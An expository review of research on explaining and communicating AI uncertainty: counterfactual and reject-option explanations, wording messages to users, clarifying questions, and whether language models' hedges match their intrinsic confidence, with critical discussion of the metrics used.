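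Le and colleagues tested both versions with 180 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half worked with predictions of income and half with predictions of whether employees would leave their company. Within each half, 30 people saw tables, 30 saw graphs and 30 saw no explanation. Each question described three people, and participants had to choose the one for whom the model's confidence would be highest. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and "I don't have enough information" scored zero.

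Both versions improved understanding, measured by these points, and trust, measured by a questionnaire. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022), gives the effect sizes as rank correlations. Zero means no difference from the group without explanations, and 1 means that everyone with an explanation scored higher than everyone without one.

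| Effect compared with no explanation | Table | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, income | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Understanding, employees | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Trust, income | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Trust, employees | 0.34 | 0.43 |

Graphs and tables didn't differ significantly in their effect on understanding. Participants in the income study trusted the model more and were more satisfied with the explanation when they saw graphs, but neither measure differed significantly in the employee study.

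The gains in understanding may be smaller than they appear from these figures, because some questions were about the same values shown in the explanation. Participants could look up the answer, for example which occupation had the highest score. When the question involved categories such as occupation, about 90% or more of the reasons participants gave for correct answers relied on the examples without mentioning any general pattern. The trust result is harder to interpret because participants didn't have to judge whether the predictions were correct. They may have trusted the model more without getting better at telling when to trust it.

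Participants' written reasons show how people misread counterfactuals. When numbers stood for categories, as with job levels, many assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. This assumption accounted for 39 of 41 coded errors on such questions in the employee study with tables, and 21 of 27 with graphs. Others looked for the closest example instead of the trend. Asked to choose among daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, one person picked 247 because it was closest to the 400 in the explanation, although the model was more confident at lower rates. Some who saw graphs wouldn't extend the line beyond the values shown.

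### Why a system declined to answer

When a system abstains, a counterfactual can show what would have been enough to get an answer. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, study classifiers that store typical examples of each class, called prototypes, and give a new case the label of the nearest one. One way to measure certainty uses the distance d₁ to the nearest prototype and the distance d₂ to the nearest prototype of a different class:

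certainty = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

With distances of 4 and 6, the certainty is 0.2, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 would abstain. A change that made the distances 3 and 7 would raise the certainty to 0.4, and the system would answer. The certainty is also low for a case far from every prototype: at distances of 104 and 106, it is about 0.01. A low score can therefore come from either a borderline case or an unfamiliar one. The counterfactual may help to separate them, since an unfamiliar case usually needs a much larger change.

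The researchers tested whether these counterfactuals find the real cause of a rejection. They added noise to 30% of the features and explained only the cases that the system rejected because of the noise. With the certainty measure above, the counterfactuals included 96% to 100% of the noisy features on average. With a measure of distance from the boundary between classes, the counterfactuals included only 45% to 72%.

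Both results need qualification because the scores depend on how many features a counterfactual changes. A counterfactual that changes every feature will always include the noisy ones. The nearest accepted case from the training data differed from a rejected wine in all 13 features, so it scored 100% without singling out any cause. The other counterfactuals scored low partly because they changed few features. In the breast-cancer data, nine of the 30 features were noisy, but counterfactuals based on distance from the boundary changed only about four features on average. Even if all four were noisy, they would be less than half of the noisy features. If a faulty machine spoils nine readings and correcting four is enough to get an answer, the smallest change will leave out the other five.

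Artelt, Visser and Hammer (2022), in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject*, extend the idea to any classifier. They generate cases similar to the rejected one, record which of them the system rejects, train a small decision tree to imitate those decisions, and derive the counterfactual from the tree. These counterfactuals usually changed about one feature and identified between 4% and 50% of the noisy features. The tree was also sometimes a poor imitation. For one combination of classifier and data, it reproduced the original rejection only 31% of the time, so most of its explanations there were for rejections it didn't predict.

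Users can also benefit from knowing which changes would make no difference. In *Even if* (2022), Artelt and Hammer explain why a model abstains using sets of semifactuals, which are changes that leave the outcome the same. For example, a patient might learn that the system would have abstained even if their blood pressure had been normal, and so avoid a pointless second reading.

Some systems abstain for reasons other than low confidence. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can withhold a confident prediction if it looks discriminatory. It checks, among other things, whether similar people from another group received better outcomes. In such a case, explaining how to raise the model's confidence would not address the reason it abstained.

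### A guarantee compared with a heuristic

In *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, Fernandes and Rocha (2026) take the opposite approach to explaining rejection. Their method, MINABRO, finds the smallest set of features whose actual values guarantee that the system will abstain, whatever values the other features take. It works for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. The system abstains if the total falls between two thresholds.

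Suppose a model has three features that range from 0 to 1 and calculates its score as 4A + B − C − 2. It abstains when the score is between −1.2 and 1.2. A case with A = 0.5, B = 0.9 and C = 0.2 scores 0.7, so the model abstains. With A fixed at 0.5, the score becomes B − C, which can only range from −1 to 1, so the model abstains whatever the values of B and C. Fixing only B and C doesn't guarantee that it abstains, because the score could then be anything from −1.3 to 2.7.

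The user can therefore see that measuring B and C again is pointless unless A changes too. Raising A to 0.63 would give a score of 1.22 and produce an answer. In general, any change that produces an answer must alter at least one feature in the guaranteed set. MINABRO calculates the highest and lowest scores that the features outside the set could produce, and uses an optimisation program to find the smallest set of fixed features.

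Fernandes and Rocha compared it with Anchors, a heuristic that tests rules on random samples and looks for one that holds at least 95% of the time. The averages for rejected cases were:

| Data and number of features | Features named by MINABRO | Features named by Anchors | MINABRO's time | Anchors' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, 8 | 8 | 5.3 | 0.002 s | 1.3 s |
| Spam, 57 | 44.0 | 2.2 | 0.006 s | 14.5 s |
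| Images of 3s and 8s, 784 pixels | 533 | 0 | 0.17 s | 301 s |

The heuristic's explanations are much shorter, but they can miss what caused the rejection, and on the images it identified no features. MINABRO's explanations are correct for the model and fast to compute, but a lay reader can't use a list of 533 pixels or of all eight entries in a diabetes patient's record. The range of scores that leads to rejection was very narrow in the diabetes data, so letting even one feature vary could move the score outside it. MINABRO's guarantee also covers every combination of values, including impossible ones such as the pregnant man in the previous section, which can make the list longer than real cases require.

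One of the reported averages seems inconsistent with MINABRO's guarantee of finding the smallest set. For rejected heart-disease cases, its sets averaged 6.84 features, while those from AbLinRO, an older method without that guarantee, averaged 6.61. A smallest set can't be larger than another valid set for the same case, so there may be an error in the comparison or in one of the programs.

### Changes that a user can make

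A suggested change is useful only if the user can make it. A user can retake a photo in better light but can't become ten years younger, and the man in the reoffending question can't change his race or his past. Ley and colleagues suggest that offering several counterfactuals makes it more likely that one of them is possible. A system could also keep features such as age fixed during the search. If it found no change that worked, it could tell the user that nothing they can alter would help.

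Advice can also go out of date, because counterfactuals often stop working when developers retrain a model (Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin, 2026). Their paper, *AVCG*, searches for changes that work across many plausible versions of the model. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Duell and Fan, 2026) provides probabilistic guarantees that confidence will be high and will vary little between versions. Counterfactuals meant to change a decision can also produce a case about which the model is uncertain. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction to avoid such cases, and Sokol and colleagues steer the search away from both noisy and unfamiliar regions. These safeguards matter most if a system promises that a change will work, since "a sharper photo will get you an answer" needs much more support than "a sharper photo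 may help".

Even a change that reliably raises confidence may not make the answer more accurate. When latent CLUE altered uncertain 4s until the classifier was confident, the classifier labelled only 87% of them as 4 and the rest as other digits. GLAM-CLUE, which is designed specifically to produce confident 4s, reached 98%. But even a perfect score would only show that the classifier labelled the altered images as 4s, and the classifier would be no better at classifying the originals.

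People can easily confuse selecting cases the model is confident about with changing a case until the model becomes confident. On the heart-disease data, Fernandes and Rocha's classifier was right 85.6% of the time when it had to answer every case, and 96.2% of the time when it could reject 42% of them, because the accepted cases were easier to begin with. If someone changes entries in a rejected record until the system accepts it, there is no reason to expect 96% accuracy, because the edited record no longer describes a real patient. Showing people which entry would produce an answer may also tempt them to enter something false.

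A loan applicant can benefit from making the changes a counterfactual describes, but someone worried about a mole needs the right answer about the mole they have. A new photo in better light gives the model more information about that mole, so it can improve accuracy as well as confidence, perhaps by changing the answer. Brightening the old photo with software might raise confidence just as much without adding any information.

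## How is a cause of doubt turned into a message with a next step?

Attribution methods produce a list of scores, and counterfactual methods produce an altered input, but a user needs a sentence that names the cause in ordinary words and gives them something to do about it. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of a design guide from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, uses a running app as an example. It advises against the message "Be careful on your evening run" and recommends telling runners that it is after 6 p.m. and that the app's suggested routes "don't include street light data". A runner who reads that can choose a street they know is lit.

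### Matching causes to actions

Each cause of doubt calls for a different sentence and a different action.

| Cause | Example of a message | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | "Release dates differ by country. Which country do you mean?" | Ask a clarifying question |
| Missing information | "The record has no recent kidney test. Can you add one?" | Request the missing item |
| Conflicting evidence | "Two studies disagree about this. Here are the passages." | Show the conflicting passages |
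| Poor input quality | "The photo is too dark to show the mole's edge. Retake it in daylight." | Improve the input |
| Unfamiliar input | "The model learned from few scans like this one. Ask a radiologist to read it." | Refer to an expert |
| Limits of the model | "The model had the documents it needed but kept giving different answers. Ask a tax adviser." | Refer to an expert |
| Chance in the outcome | "Even with complete information, this could go either way." | Plan for both outcomes |
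| No cause found | "The model is unsure, and the system could not find out why." | Check the answer elsewhere |

*A Taxonomy for Understanding and Identifying Uncertainty in AI-Generated Responses* (Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) lists three main types of uncertainty: gaps in the model's knowledge, unclear prompts, and chance in the outcome.

Some remedies need no message. If a document is missing, the system can search for it before asking the user. When the doubt comes from randomness in text generation, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* recommends changing the sampling settings, which is the developer's job.

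The table helps only if the system has found the right cause. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4o was right only 41% of the time when it treated a question as ambiguous. A system that followed its diagnoses would have asked users to clarify clear questions more often than ambiguous ones.

Liu and colleagues improved on this by having the model write a follow-up question, then using that question to diagnose the cause of doubt. Suppose a user asks for the best yoga class "in my city", and the follow-up question asks which city they mean. The system supplies "New York" as an answer and prompts the model for a different one. The model can easily offer London, so the question has several valid answers and only the user can choose. If the follow-up question instead asks for yoga classes in New York, a model that lacks this information will tend to repeat whatever answer it was given. Repetition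 therefore suggests a missing fact that a search could find. If the follow-up question only rephrases the original, the method attributes the doubt to the model's limited capability and prompts it to reason step by step.

This raised the share of correct diagnoses from 49% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 41% to 55% for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Stronger reasoning may not be enough to fix the remaining errors. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) tested whether models can tell a question that lacks necessary details from one that exceeds their ability. Larger commercial models generally did better, but models that reason at length before answering were often worse at naming the source of their uncertainty.

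The choice of measure also affects whether the user gets a message. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) had models answer the same question repeatedly with less and less of the relevant information. The entropy of the answers rose as information was removed, but confidence did not change as it should. A system that monitors only confidence may therefore never ask for the missing item.

### Clarifying questions

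A good clarifying question names the alternatives so the user can resolve the doubt by choosing one. Recent models can write such questions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a helper tells a model which piece to place, and the description may fit more than one piece. When models asked for clarification, they almost always named the piece they might confuse with the right one. Vague hedges made up less than 1% of responses.

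The three models differed greatly in how often they asked questions. GPT-5 asked in 16.7% of turns with images and 23.8% of turns with text. The later GPT-5.5 asked in only 6.2% and 8.8%, and the older GPT-4.1 in 3.5% and 1.6%. All three asked more often when their own estimates were spread over more pieces, but the relationship was weak.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly found that models could often tell a question was ambiguous when researchers asked them directly, but rarely mentioned the ambiguity by default. Supplying documents from a search made them even less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question was ambiguous. This is a problem for any assistant with a search tool, because a document may answer one reading of a question without showing that the user meant that reading. The paper recommends training that rewards models for asking.

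Instructing a model to ask for clarification is not reliable either. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) told three models that process images and text to ask whenever they were unsure which object a description referred to. Even in this simple task, the models often failed to turn their uncertainty into a suitable request.

*CLAIM* (2026) samples several answers to the same query and treats differences in their meaning as a sign that the query may need clarifying. It also builds training examples that record how uncertainty changes after a clarification, because a question about a minor detail can leave the main doubt unresolved. Suppose half the sampled answers to the Harry Potter question give the British release date and half give the Australian one. The entropy over meanings is then ln 2, or about 0.69. Asking which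 country the user means would reduce it to zero, but asking whether they mean the film or the book would leave it unchanged, because every sampled answer is already about the film.

### Fixed templates

The simplest method is to write the message in advance and leave gaps for details such as a feature's name. Apple's advice to check the fit of the watch band after a "Poor Recording" works this way. A doctor or lawyer can approve every sentence before any user sees it, and the same diagnosis always produces the same words.

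The main risk is that the message implies more than the system has detected. For the smoker, a template might produce "Please check the entry for Smoker". If the entry is correct and the doubt comes from gaps in the training data, the clinic will find nothing wrong and perhaps trust the result more. A safer template covers both possibilities: "The entry 'Smoker: yes' contributed most to the model's doubt. Check that it is correct. If it is, rely less on this result."

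Templates also work badly when doubt comes from a combination of inputs. If a blood test causes doubt only because it contradicts a symptom, a template with one gap will name the test and leave out the contradiction.

### Rewriting scores with a language model

A language model can turn the same scores into more varied and natural text. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o for this. Its Narrator receives the most influential features with their values and SHAP scores, a note on what the model predicts, and a few sample explanations in the desired style. For example, the input might show that a house's 2,090 square feet of living space contributed 16,382.07 to its predicted price. The Narrator turns this into a sentence saying that the living space adds about $16,400 to the prediction.

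The Grader then marks the result. It also uses GPT-4o, to grade accuracy (whether the text matches the scores), completeness (whether it includes all the features) and fluency (whether it matches the style of the samples). A word count determines the grade for conciseness. Each grade is worth up to four points, for a maximum of 16.

| Samples given to the Narrator | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness | Total |
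|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 | 11.3 |
| Five written by hand | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 | 13.7 |
| One written by hand, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 | 15.0 |

The samples improved the style but reduced the accuracy. The combination with the highest total scored 3.80 for accuracy, meaning the Grader accepted about 95% of the explanations as accurate. For a medical message, a developer might reasonably prefer the wordier version with the perfect accuracy score.

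These results depend on the Grader, whose reliability is uncertain. It agreed with human labels in 96% of 50 test cases for both accuracy and completeness. But the researchers had adjusted its instructions on those same cases until agreement reached at least 95%, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would grade new cases. One set of samples, about malware in PDF files, used comparisons such as "the larger file size". The Grader gave explanations in that style zero for accuracy, probably because it had no information about typical file sizes. The Narrator had none either, so its comparisons were guesses. The Grader also rejected an accurate explanation of why a model considered a mushroom poisonous. Explingo can show a chart instead when a grade is too low, but a faulty Grader will block good explanations and may let bad ones through.

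Explingo explains predictions. Its input format could also carry uncertainty scores, though the paper doesn't test this, and a language model could misinterpret them. For example, if a blood test has a score of +0.08 because it made the predictive model less sure, the language model could write that the test made the disease more likely.

Readers may not notice errors of this kind. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023), a language model turned SHAP scores into stories, and over 90% of a general audience found them convincing. The stories also helped people answer comprehension questions about credit decisions. But fluent text would probably sound just as convincing with one of the scores reversed.

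Language models also have trouble choosing a word for the degree of doubt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on sets of 100 probability estimates for events such as floods. Each model chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how well the order of the phrases matched the order of the numbers. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, where it kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the summary figures directly didn't help, which suggests that the difficulty is in choosing the words.

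The test accounts for part of the low score. Even the most uncertain sets had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have described none of them well, yet models still lose points for leaving phrases unused. When the researchers measured uncertainty by variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Developers can avoid the problem by deciding in advance which phrase goes with which range of numbers and letting the model write only the rest of the message.

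### Evidence CLUE

Templates and rewritten scores both need a separate method to find the cause. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, extract likely causes from the model that is doing the fact-checking and have the same model explain them. Their method is called CLUE, short for Conflict- and Agreement-aware Language-model Uncertainty Explanations. It has nothing to do with latent CLUE, and the name evidence CLUE keeps the two apart. It works in four steps:

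1. The model reads a claim and two pieces of evidence, and assigns probabilities to three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. The entropy of these probabilities is the measure of doubt.
2. Evidence CLUE finds the attention head in the model's final layer that matters most for the verdict. An attention head is a component that controls how strongly the model links each token (a word or part of a word) to others. An algorithm groups tokens with strong links between two of the texts, and neighbouring tokens in a group form a span. This gives pairs of spans, such as a phrase in the claim and a phrase in the evidence, each with an importance score.
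3. GPT-4o labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The three most important pairs go into the prompt with their labels. The model states its verdict and explains how the pairs affected its certainty.

A second version also steers the model's attention while the model writes. In 100 attention heads, this version multiplies the weight of every token outside the chosen spans by 0.01 and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A head that had given the spans 20% of its attention would now give them 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.008), or about 96%. The researchers chose these heads by switching off heads one at a time and keeping those that changed the entropy most.

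However, the importance scores come from a head that matters for the verdict, and no step measures how much each pair raised the entropy. One of the top three could therefore be an agreement that made the model more certain. Evidence CLUE also looks for causes only in the evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that doubt can come from insufficient evidence or gaps in the model's knowledge, but the method would still direct the explanation towards agreements and conflicts in those cases.

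The model doesn't reliably use the pairs it receives. At best, its explanations mentioned 44% of them. That result came from Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest of the three main models, with steering. In the same test, 53% of the pairs Qwen mentioned had not been supplied. On the other dataset, that figure was 20%, but Qwen mentioned only 28% of the supplied pairs.

Mistakes in the earlier steps also reach the reader. The researchers inspected 150 pairs and found that 35 contained an incomplete or unclear span, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o mislabelled 21 pairs, often because a span was incomplete, and 13 of those appeared in the final explanations. An explanation can therefore include a nonexistent conflict or leave out a real agreement.

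The researchers asked 12 people from an online recruitment site to rank three explanations for each of 40 claims. Each of the two versions of evidence CLUE produced one explanation, and a model that had to find the relevant passages itself produced the third. Participants ranked an explanation from evidence CLUE first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion and dataset.

Evidence CLUE supplied two of every three explanations, so random rankings would have put one of them first about 67% of the time. They came first 68% of the time for overall quality, which is close to chance. The lead was clearer for helpfulness (73%) and avoiding redundancy (76%). The paper reports that both versions also ranked above the baseline on average, but agreement between participants was moderate to low.

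The study also found that the steered version did best on an automatic test of faithfulness, but participants slightly preferred the overall quality of the version without steering. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering ties the text to awkward fragments, and that the version without it has more room for points readers consider important.

### One claim from score to message

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. The claim is "Vitamin D tablets prevent colds". The first passage reports that tablets led to fewer colds among adults with low vitamin D. The second reports that they made no difference in the general population. The model assigns 0.45 to "supports", 0.40 to "refutes" and 0.15 to "neutral", which gives an entropy of 1.01 out of a possible 1.10. The system extracts these pairs:

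| First span | Second span | Importance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fewer colds" (first passage) | "no difference" (second passage) | 0.09 | Disagree |
| "prevent colds" (claim) | "no difference" (second passage) | 0.07 | Disagree |
| "prevent colds" (claim) | "fewer colds" (first passage) | 0.06 | Agree |
| "tablets" (claim) | "tablets" (second passage) | 0.02 | Agree |

The system keeps the first three pairs. A language model might turn them into "The model is unsure because the studies disagree about whether vitamin D reduces colds". This message matches the pairs but doesn't help the reader decide which study to believe.

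The most useful detail is that the studies involved different groups of people, and none of the pairs contains it. If the language model added it, the explanation would do worse on a measure that penalises additions, even though readers would probably like it more. The message can include it as something to check without presenting it as a cause of the model's doubt:

> The evidence for this claim conflicts. One study found fewer colds among people who took vitamin D, and another found no difference. The first study included only people with low vitamin D levels. A useful next step is to check whether the claim is about that group or about everyone.

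Links to the two passages would let the reader confirm the conflict and the difference between the groups. The message leaves out the entropy of 1.01, which most people wouldn't understand, and the 45% probability, which would need to be calibrated before anyone could rely on it.

### Numbers, frequencies and words

A developer who wants to show how sure the model is can use a number ("90% confident"), a frequency ("right in 180 of 200 similar cases"), or a verbal description ("very likely"). The frequency is a claim about the system's record, so converting a model's 90% into "180 of 200" without counting actual cases would invent a record.

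Guidance has favoured frequencies since the 2000s because many people misread probabilities. But according to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, the evidence that frequencies work better than percentages is inconclusive. A frequency does have the advantage of showing how much data it is based on. For example, 180 correct out of 200 and 9 correct out of 10 are both 90%, but a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 85% to 93% in the first case and from about 60% to 98% in the second.

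Words can work better than charts. In a study of 442 adults by Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016), people given uncertain information as automatically generated text made decisions that were 24% better on average than those based on graphics. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), nurses and shift planners had trouble with a common type of chart that shows a forecast as a band, which is wider on days when the forecast is less certain. When asked to find the most uncertain day, they tended to choose the one where the band reached its highest or lowest point. A short note on how to read the chart didn't stop these errors, and participants also struggled to act on the information.

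Words are less precise, since people interpret "likely" in different ways. Giving the number as well, as in "likely (about 70%)", limits the misunderstanding.

Google PAIR recommends leaving confidence out if it wouldn't affect the user's decision or could mislead them. Few people would act differently on 85.8% than on 87%, and a misleadingly high figure may lead users to accept a wrong answer. If a system uses categories such as high, medium and low, PAIR recommends telling users what to do in each case. When confidence is low, it suggests listing the leading alternatives, which prompts people to use their own judgement. For example, a system could say that a photo might show New York, Tokyo or Los Angeles.

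The amount of explanation should also depend on the stakes. A navigation app doesn't need to explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but for a trip to the airport, the guide suggests mentioning that traffic data refreshes only once an hour, so the traveller can allow extra time.

### Wording for patients

Patients often want to know whether a prediction applies to them. In *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024) examined feedback from 44 users, 37 of them patients, on an online tool that estimates the chance of having a baby through IVF. The tool gave both a percentage and a frequency. For example, it might give a chance of 35.04% for one cycle of treatment and explain that about 35 in 100 couples would have a baby. Even so, 24% of the patients said they didn't understand what their results meant. The most common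 question was whether the prediction still applied to someone with a characteristic that the tool hadn't asked about.

The tool uses British data from 1999 to 2008 and leaves out smoking and body mass index, both of which affect fertility. If a patient wants to know what difference smoking makes, the message has to make clear that the calculation doesn't include it, because better wording for the 35% won't answer that question.

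Sivaprasad and Reiter also describe a model of heart-disease risk that was right for 92% of test patients. The model puts patients into groups and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. One low-risk group contained 1,519 people from the training data and another contained only 19, so there is much less evidence for the second group's prediction. The paper expresses this difference as a p-value and treats a p-value of 0 as 100% confidence. But a p-value isn't the chance that a prediction is correct, and a message based on that reading would mislead patients. A clearer and more accurate message would be "This estimate is based on only 19 people in your group."

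Even a large group doesn't make an individual's risk precise. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) trained 59,400 models to diagnose ovarian cancer, varying the data, the modelling choices and the way clinics took measurements. More training data made the estimates more stable, but the differences due to modelling choices and clinical settings remained large. A model can therefore perform well across a population while a patient's own estimate depends heavily on choices that the patient never hears about. For the IVF tool, the two decimal places in 35.04% suggest a precision that the estimate doesn't have. A more useful message would be:

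> The calculator estimates that about 35 in 100 couples with answers like yours would have a baby after one cycle. It uses British records from 1999 to 2008 and does not account for smoking or weight. Your clinic can discuss how smoking, weight and newer treatments could change your chances.

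## Can a language model accurately report its own doubts?

If a model could describe its own uncertainty accurately, a chatbot wouldn't need a separate method for finding the cause of its doubt. The model would have to state how unsure it is, for instance by writing "probably" only when it is fairly sure, and what it is unsure about, for instance by naming the other answers it might have given. Researchers test these two abilities separately, because a model could hedge at the right moments and still name the wrong alternatives.

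### Matching the hedge to the confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, call an answer faithful if each assertion in it sounds as certain as the model is. For each assertion A, they compare two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness, dec(A), is the probability that a reader would give to A after reading only the answer. Intrinsic confidence, conf(A), is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that don't contradict A. A language model does the scoring for both. The faithfulness of an answer with n assertions is

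F = 1 − (1/n) Σ |dec(A) − conf(A)|

Suppose an answer says without hedging that Barack Obama is a politician, then gives his year of birth as 1961 but adds "I think" and "I'm not sure". The first claim sounds certain and all 20 further answers agree with it, so the gap between expressed confidence and agreement is 0. A reader might give the second claim a 50% chance of being true, while 14 of the 20 further answers (70%) agree with it, so the gap is 0.2. The average gap is 0.1, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

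The score measures only how consistent the model's answers are, so a model that gives the same wrong date every time should state it without hedging to score well. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) accept this in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They take "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They prefer hedging to abstention because abstaining also withholds correct answers. They simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has confidence scores about as informative as those in published studies. To bring the errors down to 5%, the model had to discard 52% of its correct answers.

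A model that always sounds certain would score high on a simple average of F across questions if the questions were easy for it. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average F within each band, and then average the bands. They call the result cMFG, for conditional mean faithful generation. A model that always sounds certain gets a cMFG of 0.5, which they treat as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence.

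That baseline is too generous to the models. If every level of confidence counts equally, simple arithmetic gives these scores:

| How the model words its answers | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Always certain | 0.50 |
| A random level of decisiveness each time | 0.67 |
| Always "the chances are about even" | 0.75 |
| Decisiveness always equal to confidence | 1.00 |

A model could score 0.75 by attaching the same hedge to every answer, which would not help users decide which answers to check. A score of 0.75 or lower therefore needs other supporting evidence, such as a correlation between decisiveness and confidence.

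### Scores since 2024

In the first tests, Yona and colleagues gave five models from Google and OpenAI factual questions that each had a single right answer. Without instructions to hedge, the models never did, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if uncertain, Gemini Ultra scored 0.70 on one set of questions. GPT-4 reached 0.63 when given examples. Even then, how decisively the models answered was only weakly correlated with their confidence.

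In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 16 models and ten datasets, including maths, science and common-sense questions. They also changed how decisiveness was scored, because in their check the 2024 method had a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, compared with 0.67 for their new method. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. The best simple prompt for each dataset raised that to between 0.50 and 0.62. For 14 of the 16 models, average decisiveness had no statistically significant correlation with average confidence across the datasets.

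Their remedy, also called MetaFaith, is a better prompt. One language model writes instructions for another that describe the second model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and include examples of hedging language. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, this raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 0.60 to 0.73. Without the claim about sensing uncertainty, the hedging examples raised the scores to 0.69 and 0.67, so at least half of the improvement came from the examples.

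Human annotators preferred the MetaFaith answers to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time. This is good evidence that people like the answers, but annotators may prefer cautious answers whether or not the caution matches the model's confidence. The best cMFG scores only equal what a model would earn by always saying its confidence was "about even". The prompts may well have made the hedges more accurate, but cMFG alone can't show that they did.

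Calibration methods, which make a model's confidence match its accuracy, didn't improve faithfulness. One method, which has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, cut GPT-4o mini's faithfulness score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.21. A developer who wants hedges that are both faithful and calibrated has to test for each.

### Does "probably" mean the same thing twice?

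These scores are based on the assumption that models use hedges the way people do. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way, so a regular user could learn that its "perhaps" means about 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each hedging phrase, they calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing it.

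The average confidence for each phrase changed from task to task. Using GPT-5's averages to predict its confidence in new sentences with the same phrases gives a typical error of 0.11 if the questions come from the same dataset and 0.26 if they come from another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its averages hardly differed between phrases, with a standard deviation of only 8% of the mean. If the mean were 0.80, a typical phrase would lie within about 0.06 of it, so a user would gain little from learning the average for each phrase.

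Most models seemed to keep their phrases in the same order across tasks, but the ranking included sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. With these models, a user can learn something from whether there is a hedge, but not much from which hedge it is.

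Liu and Cohan also tried a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models, and it made the phrases even more alike. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation dropped from 29% of the mean to 13%. This is consistent with the suspicion that such prompts mostly produce more hedging, though four models are too few to be sure.

### Three estimates, three verdicts

All of these studies estimate intrinsic confidence by asking the question again and comparing the answers. This is awkward for reasoning models, which write out many steps before answering, because a second attempt may take completely different steps. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the confidence of each step in three ways. One uses the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. Another uses the probabilities of the words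 it might write next. The third generates ten new continuations from the same point and counts how many agree with the original step.

The three estimates can lead to opposite conclusions about the same text. The reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had an average decisiveness of 0.83 on problems from AIME, a US maths competition.

| Basis of the estimate | Average confidence | What it implies about the wording |
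|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.76 | Too sure |
| Word probabilities | 0.91 | Too hesitant |
| New continuations | 0.73 | Too sure |

The choice can also change which model looks more faithful. Averaged over five datasets, this model did better than the larger QwQ-32B by the first two estimates and slightly worse by the third. (Gani and colleagues used a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model actually shows, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

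Some of the disagreement comes from scaling. To fit the word-probability estimate between 0 and 1, the researchers divided a raw score by eight, which they chose after looking at typical values, and capped the result. A different divisor would have changed the size of the gap. But scaling can't explain all of the disagreement, because changing the divisor barely affects a ranking, and over whole reasoning traces decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the word-probability estimate and only 0.10 with the estimate from new continuations. The estimators probably measure different things. If so, "the model's confidence" may not be a single quantity that its wording could match.

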